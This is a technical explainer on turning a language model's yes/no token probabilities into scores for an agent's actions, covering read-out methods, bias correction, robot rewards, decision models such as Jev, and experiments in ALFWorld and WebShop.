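# Scoring an agent's actions with a language model's yes/no answers

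## What a yes/no score is and what an agent needs it for

A yes/no score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much probability a language model gives to "Yes" when a program asks it a yes/no question. Researchers use these scores to rate the actions of an agent, which is a system that acts step by step in an environment, such as a program that shops on a website or a robot in a kitchen. The question may be whether an action is possible, makes sense, or helped. The model that answers is called the judge. This method is attractive mainly because the judge needs no training on the specific task. The same model can rate a command in a kitchen and a click in a web shop with only a change to the text of the question.

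### From the next word to a score

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) uses the example "Thanks for all the", where the model assigns some probability to "fish" and some to every other token it has, and these add up to 1. To write text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again (Vassar College lecture slides, 2025).

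The program can also read the distribution directly, without drawing from it. Slides from Stanford University show how to classify a sentence this way. The program gives the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compares the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative".

A yes/no score applies the same trick to actions. The prompt describes the situation and the action, asks the question and ends with "Answer:", so that the next token ought to be "Yes" or "No". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, built prompts of this kind for one of the six judges they compared, with an added instruction to return exactly one of the two words. They then computed

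s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities of the two words at the answer position. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.60 and "No" gets 0.20, while the other 0.20 goes to openings such as "It" or "Probably". Then s = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The division removes the stray 0.20, and a score of 0.5 now means that the two words were equally likely. Strictly, the number describes a prediction about text. Whether actions with a score of 0.75 deserve a yes three times in four is a separate matter, which only a test on labelled cases can settle. (Since September 2026 companies have also released decision models, which return probabilities for given answers and write no text at all.)

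### Too many commands

Text adventure games show why an agent might want such a number. The player reads a description of a place and types a command. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) calculates that the game Zork, with its vocabulary of 697 words, allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Nearly all are nonsense, like "eat troll with egg". Only a tiny fraction are what the paper calls admissible, meaning that the game can parse them and they change its state. The agent still has to choose well among the admissible commands. In one room of Zork, a door is nailed shut and a rug covers a trap door, so a human player would try "move rug" before "knock on door".

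Three years earlier, *What can you do with a rock?* (Fulda, Ricks and colleagues, 2017) had addressed this problem using affordances. An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is something a given agent can do with its surroundings in their present state. An unlocked door, for example, affords opening. Fulda and colleagues acknowledged that they were looking for something slightly different, namely actions that "seem reasonable". Eating a pencil is physically possible, but an agent trying to make progress should not spend time on it.

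Their source of common sense was Wikipedia, by way of word vectors. The algorithm word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers according to the contexts in which the word appears, so that words with similar uses lie close together. The researchers took 15 model pairs, among them "sing song", "drink water" and "ride horse". In each pair they subtracted the noun's vector n from the verb's vector v, and they averaged the differences over the m pairs:

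a = (1/m) Σ (vᵢ − nᵢ)

The result is a vector, a, that points roughly from a thing to what people do with it. The program adds a to a new noun's vector and looks up the nearest verbs. The verbs for "sword" are fairly good ("vanquish", "duel", "unsheathe" and "wield"). "Apple" yields "package", "program", "release" and "sync", because Wikipedia has more text about the company than about the fruit.

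The method was crude, but it helped. It cut the agent's choice from 1,000 verbs to 30 in each state, and its choice of nouns to 15 at most. The agent scored points in 16 of 50 games, compared with 12 for an agent without the method, and its peak score rose from 4.45% of the maximum to 31.45%. Having fewer verbs to try does not fully explain the gain, because when Fulda and colleagues picked 30 verbs at random instead, the selection often left out the verb the game required.

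The weakness of this calculation is that it uses only the noun. "Door" has the same vector whether the door is open or nailed shut. Yao and colleagues addressed this by training a language model, GPT-2, on transcripts of people playing 590 games. Given the latest two observations, their model proposed 30 commands to fit them, and an agent that chose among those commands scored 69% higher on average than the best earlier system. Asking a general-purpose model a yes/no question also gives the model the situation, but doesn't require transcripts of human play.

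### Rewards that come late

The large choice of commands matters more because the environment mostly gives no sign, after each command, of how well the agent is doing. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, has terms for describing this problem. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action: given the task and the current observation, it assigns a probability to each action. In recent work the policy is usually itself a language model. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task. A reward is a number the environment returns, which may stay at zero until the attempt is over. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, for attempts of up to 50 steps.

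Training then makes each action more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better the action did than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method, gets its baseline by running the policy several times on the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the value of one completion relative to its peers. If four of eight attempts succeed, and success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.

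Plain GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. If an agent finds the right mug and heats it but then leaves it in the wrong room, even the heating gets −1. Opening six drawers for no reason earns +1 for each drawer if the agent goes on to succeed. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no information about which actions to prefer. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem and are still working on it. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) takes it as its starting point.

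One remedy needs no judge. Feng and colleagues noticed that attempts at the same task often pass through identical states, because agents return to states they have already visited. They compared the actions the agent took from each such state and gave more credit to those with better results. This improved on GRPO by more than 12% in one test environment and more than 9% in another. The method works only when identical states recur. A judge that scores each action separately doesn't need repeated states, but its scores have to be right.

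### ALFWorld and WebShop

Papers in this literature often use the two environments from that experiment. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns a visual simulator of household chores into a text game with 120 rooms and six types of task. In the simplest type, the agent puts an object somewhere. In others, it must first clean, heat or cool the object. The agent reads a description of what is in front of it and replies with a command. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command, including "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". When a command fails, the game displays "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

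Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train an agent here by reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for reaching the goal, but it made no progress. The agent composed its commands token by token, and they estimated the chance of producing a valid ten-token command at random at about 7 in 10⁴⁴. Researchers now usually supply a list of the commands that the game will accept, which helps a great deal but still leaves many wrong choices. In one state that Feng and colleagues print, the agent has to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. It is at a dining table that holds a cup, a potato, a spoon and other things, but no mug. Seven of the roughly 35 commands on the list pick up something from the table, and none of those seven helps with the task.

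*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping requests. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options such as size and colour, and buys a product. The purchase ends the attempt, and only then does the agent get a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the share of the requirements that the product meets, multiplied by a factor that falls if the product is of the wrong type. An attempt counts as a success only if the reward is 1. One request asks for a black-and-blue sneaker, good in rain, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. It has four requirements (two attributes, one option and a price), so the right shoe in the wrong colour earns 3/4.

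Feng and colleagues reproduce a product page that has 23 commands. One of them, "Buy now", is available as soon as the page opens, before the agent has chosen a colour or size.

### Possible, plausible, useful

The task of putting a heated mug on the table shows what a judge has to tell apart. Liu and colleagues use nearly the same task. The agent is standing at the table holding a cold mug, and the microwave is across the kitchen, out of reach. The agent might consider these four commands.

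| Command | Possible? | Plausible? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat mug with microwave | no, the microwave is out of reach | yes | no |
| examine table | yes | yes | no, the agent has just read what is on it |
| put mug on table | yes | yes | no, the mug is still cold |
| go to microwave | yes | yes | yes |

An action is plausible if it makes sense in the situation described. All four commands are plausible, since people do all of these things in kitchens. A plausibility test is useful for removing "eat troll with egg" and the 200 billion commands like it, but it cannot help an agent that has already narrowed its options to these four.

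Affordance in the strict sense means whether an action is possible in the current state of the world. Only the first command fails, and a judge has to know where the agent is standing to see why. ALFWorld and WebShop can settle the matter by listing the valid commands. But when Shridhar and colleagues trained agents on such lists, the agents overfitted without learning affordances or preconditions, and they completed no tasks when they moved to the visual simulator, which provides no list. A robot in a real kitchen also has to act without one.

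Whether an action is useful depends on the goal, and often on the order of the steps. If the task didn't include the word "heated", "put mug on table" would complete it. With the word included, it is the most misleading of the four actions, because it is possible and plausible and satisfies half of the instruction in a single step. An agent that chooses it then has to pick the mug up again, go to the microwave, heat the mug, come back and put it down, which makes six commands in total instead of four. Liu and colleagues report that many of the failed attempts in their experiments ended this way, with a cold mug on the table.

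A high score means little unless one knows which question the judge answered. If the task is to heat a mug, a judge is still correct to answer "Yes" to "Is it possible to put the mug on the table?", but an agent designed to treat that answer as advice will put the mug down without heating it.

### Two places for the score

The score can guide the agent while it works. Before each step, a program asks the judge about every candidate command, then picks the one with the highest score or discards those with low scores. Google's robot system SayCan similarly combined two related kinds of score in 2022. The judge has only the text of the steps so far, so it has to give "put mug on table" a low score before anything has gone wrong. This method also requires many questions, up to 1,750 for one attempt with 35 candidates at each of 50 steps.

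The score can also serve as a reward in training. The program lets the agent finish, asks the judge only about the actions the agent took, and uses the answers to adjust the advantages, so that the steps of one attempt no longer all get the same credit. Each attempt needs at most 50 questions, but a training run on the scale of Feng and colleagues', with 150 rounds of 128 attempts, could need up to 960,000. Because the attempt is already finished, the judge can receive the whole trajectory, including the part where the agent picks the cold mug up again and carries it to the microwave. After training, the agent acts without a judge.

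Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. If the judge overrates "put mug on table" during a task, the agent loses a few steps or, at worst, fails that attempt. If the judge overrates it throughout training, the policy learns to put cold mugs on tables.

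## Getting a number out of the model

Suppose a program asks the judge whether "put mug on table" would be a useful next step while the mug is still cold. The right answer is no. The program can turn the judge's reply into a number in several ways, called read-outs. With the same model and question, different read-outs can give 0.70, 0.60 or 0.39. An agent that discards every action scored below 0.5 would keep the command with either of the first two scores and discard it with the third.

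### Reading the first token

The most direct read-out is the yes/no score taken from the first token of the answer. It needs one run of the model and one token of output. Its formula treats each word as a single token, but a model's vocabulary usually contains several versions of both, with and without a capital letter or a space in front. Suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability |
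|---|---|
| Yes | 0.42 |
| yes | 0.06 |
| No | 0.18 |
| no | 0.14 |
| anything else | 0.20 |

If the program counts only the capitalised forms, the score is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. If it merges the variants, the score is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. Merging makes more sense, because "yes" and "Yes" are the same answer. The program has to add up the variants before it divides. Averaging the separate ratios, 0.70 for the capitalised forms and 0.30 for the others, would give 0.50, because it would give the rarer spellings as much weight as the common ones. The program also has to apply the same rule to every action, or some differences between scores will come from spelling.

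The last row of the table also matters because dividing by P(Yes) + P(No) hides how large that sum is. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score, 0.75, as 0.60 and 0.20, although in the first case 96% of the probability is on other ways of starting the reply. A large remainder usually means that the model was about to do something other than answer, such as explain itself, refuse, start reasoning or add formatting, but it can also mean that the question has no yes/no answer. It is worth storing the sum with every score and rewording the prompt if the sum is low. An instruction to return only one of the two words, like the one in Liu and colleagues' prompt, also helps prevent replies such as "No doubt it helped".

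These methods require access to the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the whole distribution. Commercial interfaces vary in the access they give. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) obtained token probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only for prompts in chat format. Liu and colleagues obtained them for the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, they used a number that the model wrote in its response instead of token probabilities.

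An interface may also list only the most likely tokens, and "No" may not be among them. P(No) is then known only to be at most the smallest probability on the list. If that probability is 0.001 and "Yes" has 0.95, the missing value hardly matters, since the score must be above 0.998. If "Yes" has 0.02, it matters much more, since the score could be anywhere from about 0.95 to 1.

### Log-odds and a leaning toward "Yes"

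A program can also express the answer as log-odds, ln(P(Yes) / P(No)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a score of 0.5, and positive values favour "Yes". The conversion loses no information, but it stretches the two ends of the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009, while their log-odds differ by 2.3, so an average of log-odds gives near-certain answers much more weight than an average of scores does.

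Log-odds make it easy to correct a judge that leans toward "Yes" regardless of the question. The program measures this bias by sending the same prompt with the content removed. Suppose this empty prompt scores 0.70, which is 0.85 in log-odds. The merged score for the cold mug was 0.60, or 0.41 in log-odds. Subtracting gives 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44, which converts back to a score of about 0.39. A corrected score below 0.5 means the judge was less inclined to say "Yes" about the mug than to the empty prompt.

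Zhao and colleagues introduced this correction in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that when GPT-3 classified texts, mostly with a few worked examples in the prompt, it favoured some labels regardless of the text. To correct for this, they replaced the text with a content-free input such as "N/A" and measured each label's probability. They then divided each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the content-free input, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With two labels, this is the same as subtracting the log-odds for the content-free input from the log-odds for the real text.

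The correction subtracts the same amount from every candidate action's log-odds, so their order stays the same and an agent that picks the highest-scoring action makes the same choice. The correction matters when a program compares scores with a fixed threshold or compares answers to differently worded questions.

The correction can also make the scores worse, because an empty prompt sometimes has a right answer. If the question is "Did this action help toward the goal?" and there is no action, "No" is a sensible reply. If the judge gives the empty prompt a score of 0.10, the correction treats this as a bias toward "No" and raises the cold mug's score from 0.60 to 0.93.

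The leaning may also vary from case to case, for example between short and long histories, and a single constant cannot then remove it. One could keep the situation in the prompt and blank out only the action, which takes one extra question per step, but the question may still have a right answer without the action. If most of the actions deserve a yes, the leaning is partly knowledge, which the correction would discard. Labelled cases are a safer basis for a correction than an empty prompt.

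### When the interface returns only text

If the probabilities are hidden, the program can ask the same question many times and use the share of "Yes" replies as an estimate of the probability. This method automatically counts spelling variants together, and a reply that opens with "Probably" can still count if it goes on to give an answer.

Sampling adds noise. With n samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so for a true value of 0.60, 20 samples give an error of about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 96 samples. Near the ends of the scale, sampling loses distinctions that token probabilities keep. An action with a true value of 0.97 gets 20 yeses out of 20 more than half the time, and then ties with an action at 0.999. Sampling also requires more answers from the model. At 20 samples per question, the 1,750 questions of a long attempt require 35,000 samples.

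The sampling temperature matters as well. This setting controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens when it draws one, and only a temperature of 1 reproduces the model's own probabilities. At 0 the reply is the same nearly every time. At 0.5, with only "Yes" and "No" to choose from, a true value of 0.60 shows up as 0.69. (Sampling has another use when the model reasons before it answers, because each sample then contains a different chain of reasoning.)

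When the model's probabilities are hidden, a simpler option is to ask it to write the number itself. Liu and colleagues asked for a value between 0 and 1 in a small block of JSON, a text format that programs can parse. This works with any interface. It also suits questions that begin "What is the probability that", which don't fit a yes/no reply. The single-token version of their judge needed an extra instruction for these questions, telling it to decide whether the event would occur.

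A number that the model writes as text may not match the token probability it would give to "Yes". Written numbers are also likely to cluster on values such as 0.8 and 0.9, which leaves many actions tied.

Liu and colleagues compared written numbers with first-token probabilities on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, using the same question about the actions in 462 recorded ALFWorld attempts. Of the actions that achieved a subgoal, 49.6% were missing from the top of the judge's ranking with written numbers and 41.8% with first-token probabilities. The gap was much larger for actions that changed nothing, which belong at the bottom of the ranking. Of these, 80.8% were missing from the bottom with written numbers and 51.3% with first-token probabilities. The cost ratios in the paper imply that the first-token scores were also about 15% cheaper. The comparison is close to clean, though the instructions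 about answer format had to differ.

The advantage was less consistent when the same model had to choose actions from a list. On one set of ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded 49.3% of the time with written probabilities and 45.0% with token probabilities. On another set, the rates were 38.8% and 58.2%. Each agent tried each task only once, and the two sets favored different methods, so these results don't support a general rule about which method is better for choosing actions.

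### Scoring the action's own words

A program can also score an action without asking a question, by giving the model the situation and measuring how likely the model is to continue with the words "go to microwave". This likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens, each given the ones before it. Google's SayCan used this kind of score for the language half of its calculation.

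One problem is that longer commands tend to get lower likelihoods, because every additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a command of three tokens gets 0.125 and a command of six gets 0.016, regardless of which action is better. The usual remedy is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, but this favours long commands with predictable endings. ALFWorld has commands like "take mug 3 from coffeemachine 1". Once the model has the first words, the rest is almost forced, because the mug is at the coffee machine. Suppose the first token has a probability of only 0.02 and the next seven have 0.99 each. The average then corresponds to a probability of 0.61 per token, which is higher than the 0.30 for the one-token command "look", although the model is 15 times as likely to start with "look" as with the first token of the longer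 command.

The other problem is that different phrasings of the same action compete for probability. The model may give a total probability of 0.5 to going to the microwave, but split it evenly among five phrasings. "Go to microwave" then gets 0.1 and ranks below "examine table" at 0.2. Researchers call this surface form competition. It causes real trouble in text games, where commands are worded unusually. In the ALFWorld logs that Liu and colleagues print, the command for putting a mug away is "move mug 3 to cabinet 1", which few people would write unprompted.

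A yes/no question avoids both problems. The action's wording is in the prompt, so its length and style don't directly lower its score, and the answer is always one of the same two words. The program could also avoid both problems by labeling the candidates A, B, C and so on and reading the probabilities of the labels, which takes only one question per step. But these probabilities add up to 1 across the list, so they show which action the model ranks highest, not whether any of them is good.

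### TOPReward: the probability of "True" as a reward

The most detailed measurements of a read-out of this kind come from robotics. Chen and colleagues wanted a number that rises as a robot gets closer to finishing a task, without training a model to produce it. They used models that take video as well as text. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing a given task, asks the model to decide whether that statement is true, and ends with "The answer is:". The reward at time t is

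r = ln P("True" | video up to time t, prompt)

The program picks evenly spaced points in the video and separately scores the portion from the start to each point. If the probability of "True" rises from 0.01 to 0.50 over the video, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. The formula leaves out "False", so the reward can also fall because probability has moved to some unrelated token.

The main comparison was with Generative Value Learning (GVL), which shows the model the frames in shuffled order and has it write a completion percentage for each one. The researchers measured how well each method's scores matched the true order of the frames, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (perfect). They used 33 existing robot datasets from the Open X-Embodiment collection and 497 successful recordings from their own benchmark, ManiRewardBench.

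| Model | Open X: written numbers | Open X: "True" | ManiRewardBench: written numbers | ManiRewardBench: "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 0.89 | – | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 | – | – |

With the open-weight models, the probability of "True" works far better than written numbers. Part of the gap may come from the frame order rather than the read-out, because only GVL shuffles the frames. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the probability of "True" does slightly better than Robometer, a reward model trained for this purpose, which scores 0.84 and 0.86 on the two collections. But with Gemini, written numbers did better on Open X and on all four groups of robot recordings in ManiRewardBench.

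Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is partly to blame. A chat template is the set of markers that a program wraps around a message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. They left it out with the open-weight models, so that the model continued the sentence "The answer is:". Gemini's interface doesn't allow this. When they added the template to the open-weight models without changing the question, the average on three groups of recordings dropped from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. On recordings of one two-armed robot, Qwen fell from 0.947 to 0.269. A plausible cause is that a chat model tends to start its turn with something other than a bare "True". Anyone who reads probabilities through a chat interface should first test how the format affects them.

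To choose the best answer token, they also compared each token's average probability at the end of successful and failed videos. "True" showed the largest difference, ahead of alternatives such as "Yes". But the prompt contains the word "True", which steers the model toward that answer and weakens this evidence. A prompt that asked for yes or no might work as well. The comparison also needs videos with known outcomes, so they used a little labelled data to design the method, which otherwise uses none.

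Another variant dropped the question and scored the probability of the instruction's words, given the video. It did worse, although the paper gives no figures. The researchers attribute this to the model giving a high probability to the name of any object in view. If the instruction is to peel an apple, the word "apple" becomes likely as soon as an apple appears, whether or not it has been peeled.

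The paper acknowledges a weakness in the table's correlations. The ManiRewardBench recordings behind them are all successes, so a stopwatch would score a perfect 1 without using any information about the task. To test whether the reward depends on the instruction, Chen and colleagues scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, then rescaled the results so that each video's scores summed to 1. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right instruction 0.42 of the total and Robometer gave it 0.15, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

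In a simpler check on 150 successful videos, the average reward was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with a wrong one, which correspond to typical probabilities of "True" of about 0.19 and 0.006. So the reward separates right from wrong instructions very well, but a finished task typically gets a probability far below one half. A program that treated this probability as the chance of success and accepted anything above 0.5 would reject many of the successes.

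The researchers therefore built a more elaborate score to tell successful attempts from failed ones. It has two parts, which they put on a common scale and added together. The first is how much the difference in log-probability between "True" and "False" grew from the first three portions of the video to the last three. The second is the log-odds of "Yes" in answer to a direct question about the whole video. On 150 successes and 129 failures, a random success outscored a random failure 96.5% of the time with Qwen3-VL-32B and 93.9% with the 8B model, compared with 93.0% for Robometer and 72.8% for GVL. The common scale uses the average and spread of the whole test set, so scoring a single new video on a robot would require reference values from elsewhere.

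Finally, they used the reward to train robots by imitation. For each of six tasks they recorded 50 human-guided demonstrations, some of them clumsy, and gave more weight to the moments when the reward rose. A rise of 1 in the reward multiplied a moment's weight by 1.22, with a cap at 2. The weighted training did better than plain imitation on all six tasks. Scores out of 10 rose from 7 to 10 for putting a doll in a box and from 6 to 9 for putting a cube in a cup, but only from 2 to 3 for putting a toy car in a box. With ten trials per task, the improvement across all six tasks matters more than the size of any single gain.

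### Decision models

A program can also get the number directly from a decision model. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) announced the first one, Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI. The program sends Jev a description of a situation and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A choice question returns an option from a list, with a probability for each option, and a score question returns a rating on a scale that the user defines. A yes/no question returns a single number from 0 to 1. The company calls this last type "Noul", short for Bernoulli (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

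Jev answers all the questions in a request in parallel and independently, so adding questions hardly slows it down. This suits an agent with 35 candidate commands. Almeida gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At 1,000 tokens per question, the 1,750 questions of one long attempt would cost about 7 cents.

OpenAI's version, the Decisions API, became generally available on October 22, 2026. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists the same three types of answer under slightly different names, a limit of 400 questions per request, and a price of $0.10 per million input tokens. The API accepts images as well as text. One early customer, the software company Datadog, uses it to score the risk of an agent's commands before they run. A Datadog engineer reports accuracy comparable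 to frontier models at 40 times the speed, though this is a testimonial in a product announcement. Perplexity has released a third decision model, Decider.

The companies differ in how much they disclose. Liu and colleagues note that TypeSafe has not revealed which language model, if any, Jev started from, or how the company adapted it. Almeida names the training method, "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", and says that it rewards honest probabilities. OpenAI says that its model builds on GPT-6 Luna but not what it changed. Decider is the most open of the three. Its weights are public, and Perplexity made it by fine-tuning all of Qwen3.8-27B. (In Liu and colleagues' tests, Decider and OpenAI's model both ranked actions better than their base models did when those wrote a number.)

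With a closed decision model, the user can't check how much probability fell outside "Yes" and "No", or whether the score comes from token probabilities at all. An empty prompt can still reveal a bias toward one answer, but rounding can make that bias harder to correct. When Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, asked the Decisions API whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, it returned a probability of exactly 0.0. The log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, so a program has to replace such values with something like 0.001 before subtracting log-odds. Rounded scores also tie more often.

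Jev also doesn't explain its scores. When Willison had it score San Francisco Bay Area cities on the question "Good city?", Cupertino scored highest and East Palo Alto lowest. A general model can at least give reasons, even if they are unreliable.

Decision models are still zero-shot for the user, who can write a question for a new task and get scores without collecting examples or training anything. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, contrasts this with the older practice of fine-tuning a small classifier, which needs labelled data and works for only one task. But the companies trained these models to make decisions in general, and outsiders can't check whether the closed models' training data included household games or web shops. A good result on ALFWorld may therefore come partly from training on similar tasks.

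The training also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities will be accurate on a user's own data, which is Molas's main objection. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026) found that Jev's answers with a stated probability between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

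## Choosing the question and what the model sees

A judge can give an accurate answer to the wrong question. In one attempt that Liu and colleagues recorded, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back, so the attempt succeeded. Putting the cold mug away only wasted time. A judge should still answer yes if asked whether that action was possible or whether the task succeeded afterwards, but no if asked whether the action helped.

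### Five questions about one action

The table below gives five questions and their correct answers for three versions of the mug task. In the first version, the agent puts the cold mug away and later corrects the mistake. In the second, it tries to use the microwave from across the kitchen, reads "Nothing happens", then walks over and finishes the task. In the third, it opens the microwave at the right moment but runs out of steps before it gets back to the cabinet.

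| Question | Put the cold mug in the cabinet | Heat the mug from across the kitchen | Open the microwave, then run out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it possible to do this now? | yes | no | yes |
| Does this action make sense here? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did this action help toward the goal? | no | no | yes |
| Will the task succeed after this action? | yes | yes | no |
| Is the task done? | no | no | no |

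The progress question is "Did this action help toward the goal?" and the value question is "Will the task succeed after this action?" Their right answers are opposite in all three cases, although the questions sound similar.

The value question has a definite answer only when the attempt is over. Before that, the right answer is a probability, and it depends on the agent as well as the action. An agent that notices its mistakes will recover from misplacing a mug, while a worse agent will leave it there. Opening the microwave, by contrast, is a useful step for either agent.

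The evidence needed to answer "Is the task done?" may be missing from the text or far back in it, even though the question looks like the easiest of the five. A description of a cabinet with a mug inside doesn't give the mug's temperature, so the judge has to look earlier in the transcript for the step that heated it. Sarajčić (2026), in *Jev this, Jev that*, describes a similar problem with coding agents. Jev was useful for identifying from an agent's notes which requirements the agent said it had finished, but when Sarajčić asked whether a code change completed the task, Jev too often called finished work incomplete. This is one developer's experience, but the two questions need different evidence. The notes contain the agent's claim, and only tests or a careful review can show whether the code works. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) notes that when a model controlling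 a web browser selects the action "DONE", the outcome still needs an independent check.

A model may also answer one kind of question about a situation well and another badly. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 18 systems on 19,663 situations from household games, customer service, web navigation and other settings. The systems answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or whether the rules permitted an action, and separately chose what the agent should do next. Jev answered every factual question correctly in 83.3% of the situations and chose a correct action in 76.3%. In 73.1% of the cases where it chose wrongly, all its factual answers were right. A judge that passes a test on "Is it possible?" questions therefore needs a separate test on "Did it help?" questions.

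### Six models choosing actions

Liu and colleagues used the same models to choose actions, judge recorded actions, and provide a training signal for another model. They tested three decision models and two general models, one of them with two read-outs, for a total of six systems. Neither general model reasoned before answering.

In the first role, the prompt contained the goal, the history, the current observation, the number of steps left and a list of valid commands. The question was which command would give the best chance of completing the task. The table shows success rates on 140 ALFWorld tasks. The last column combines the tasks in which the agent must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it somewhere.

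| System | All tasks | Two objects, either order | Ordered subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 42.9% | 70.8% | 14.7% |
| Decider | 63.6% | 83.3% | 41.2% |
| OpenAI's decision model | 52.9% | 62.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities | 49.3% | 79.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 45.0% | 75.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, written probabilities | 34.3% | 37.5% | 8.8% |

(On a different set of games, in rooms that don't appear in ALFWorld's training data, Jev did somewhat worse. It completed 31% in tests by Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, and 35% in tests by Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*.)

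Putting two pencils in a drawer and putting a heated mug on a table both involve two subgoals. The agent can put the pencils away in either order, but it has to heat the mug first. All six systems did much worse when the order mattered. But heating also requires a trip to an appliance, so Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test of the effect of order.

The researchers collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination, holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. With the full goal, Jev gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to commands that led toward the missing step. They then shortened the goal from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug" and left everything else the same. Jev's probability for putting the object down fell to 2.5%, and its probability for commands that led toward the missing step rose to 77.6%.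 The other five systems shifted in the same direction. So the models could identify the required step, but including an easier subgoal in the same sentence shifted probability away from it.

Adding a hint about possible dependencies between requirements barely helped, changing success rates from these situations by between −2.8 and +5.2 percentage points. An example explaining that a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table helped some systems more. With the hint and the example, Qwen with token probabilities rose from 41.7% to 58.3%, but Jev rose only from 19.0% to 24.1%, and Decider fell from 89.7% to 85.3%.

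### Judging the action afterwards

In the second role, the models scored actions that an agent had already taken. Liu and colleagues varied the question and the amount of evidence independently.

The model judges an action from either the prefix or hindsight. The prefix contains every observation and action up to and including the one being judged, but not the environment's response to it. Hindsight contains the whole trajectory, including the final observation. The researchers removed explicit success labels from both. On WebShop, they also replaced the final page, which displays the score, with a notice that shopping had ended.

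The value question asked for the probability that the agent would complete the task in the remaining steps if it took this action and then continued as before. The progress question was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?" Under the two rules that followed it, progress still counted if the agent later failed, and an unnecessary detour did not count as useful even if the agent later succeeded.

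For the first comparison, the researchers took the successful attempts that started from the 116 situations and asked the progress question about the first action in each. Jev's average score was 0.41 with the prefix and 0.59 with hindsight, and the averages of the other five systems rose too. This is weak evidence by itself, because a judge that can see a successful ending might give every action a higher score.

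The second comparison was more informative. A program used the game's internal records to sort the actions in 462 ALFWorld trajectories. Some actions, such as heating the mug, achieved a subgoal. Others, such as looking around twice in a row, changed nothing and revealed nothing new. The table gives Jev's average scores with hindsight.

| Type of action | Progress question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
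| Achieved a subgoal | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Changed nothing | 0.30 | 0.58 |

Within a trajectory, the progress question separated useful actions from idle ones by 0.36, and the value question by only 0.05. The value question did worse because a trajectory has only one outcome. Even a perfect judge that can see the mug ended up hot and in the cabinet would give every action the same score on "Will the task succeed?", including the pointless ones. The answer to the progress question still varies from action to action.

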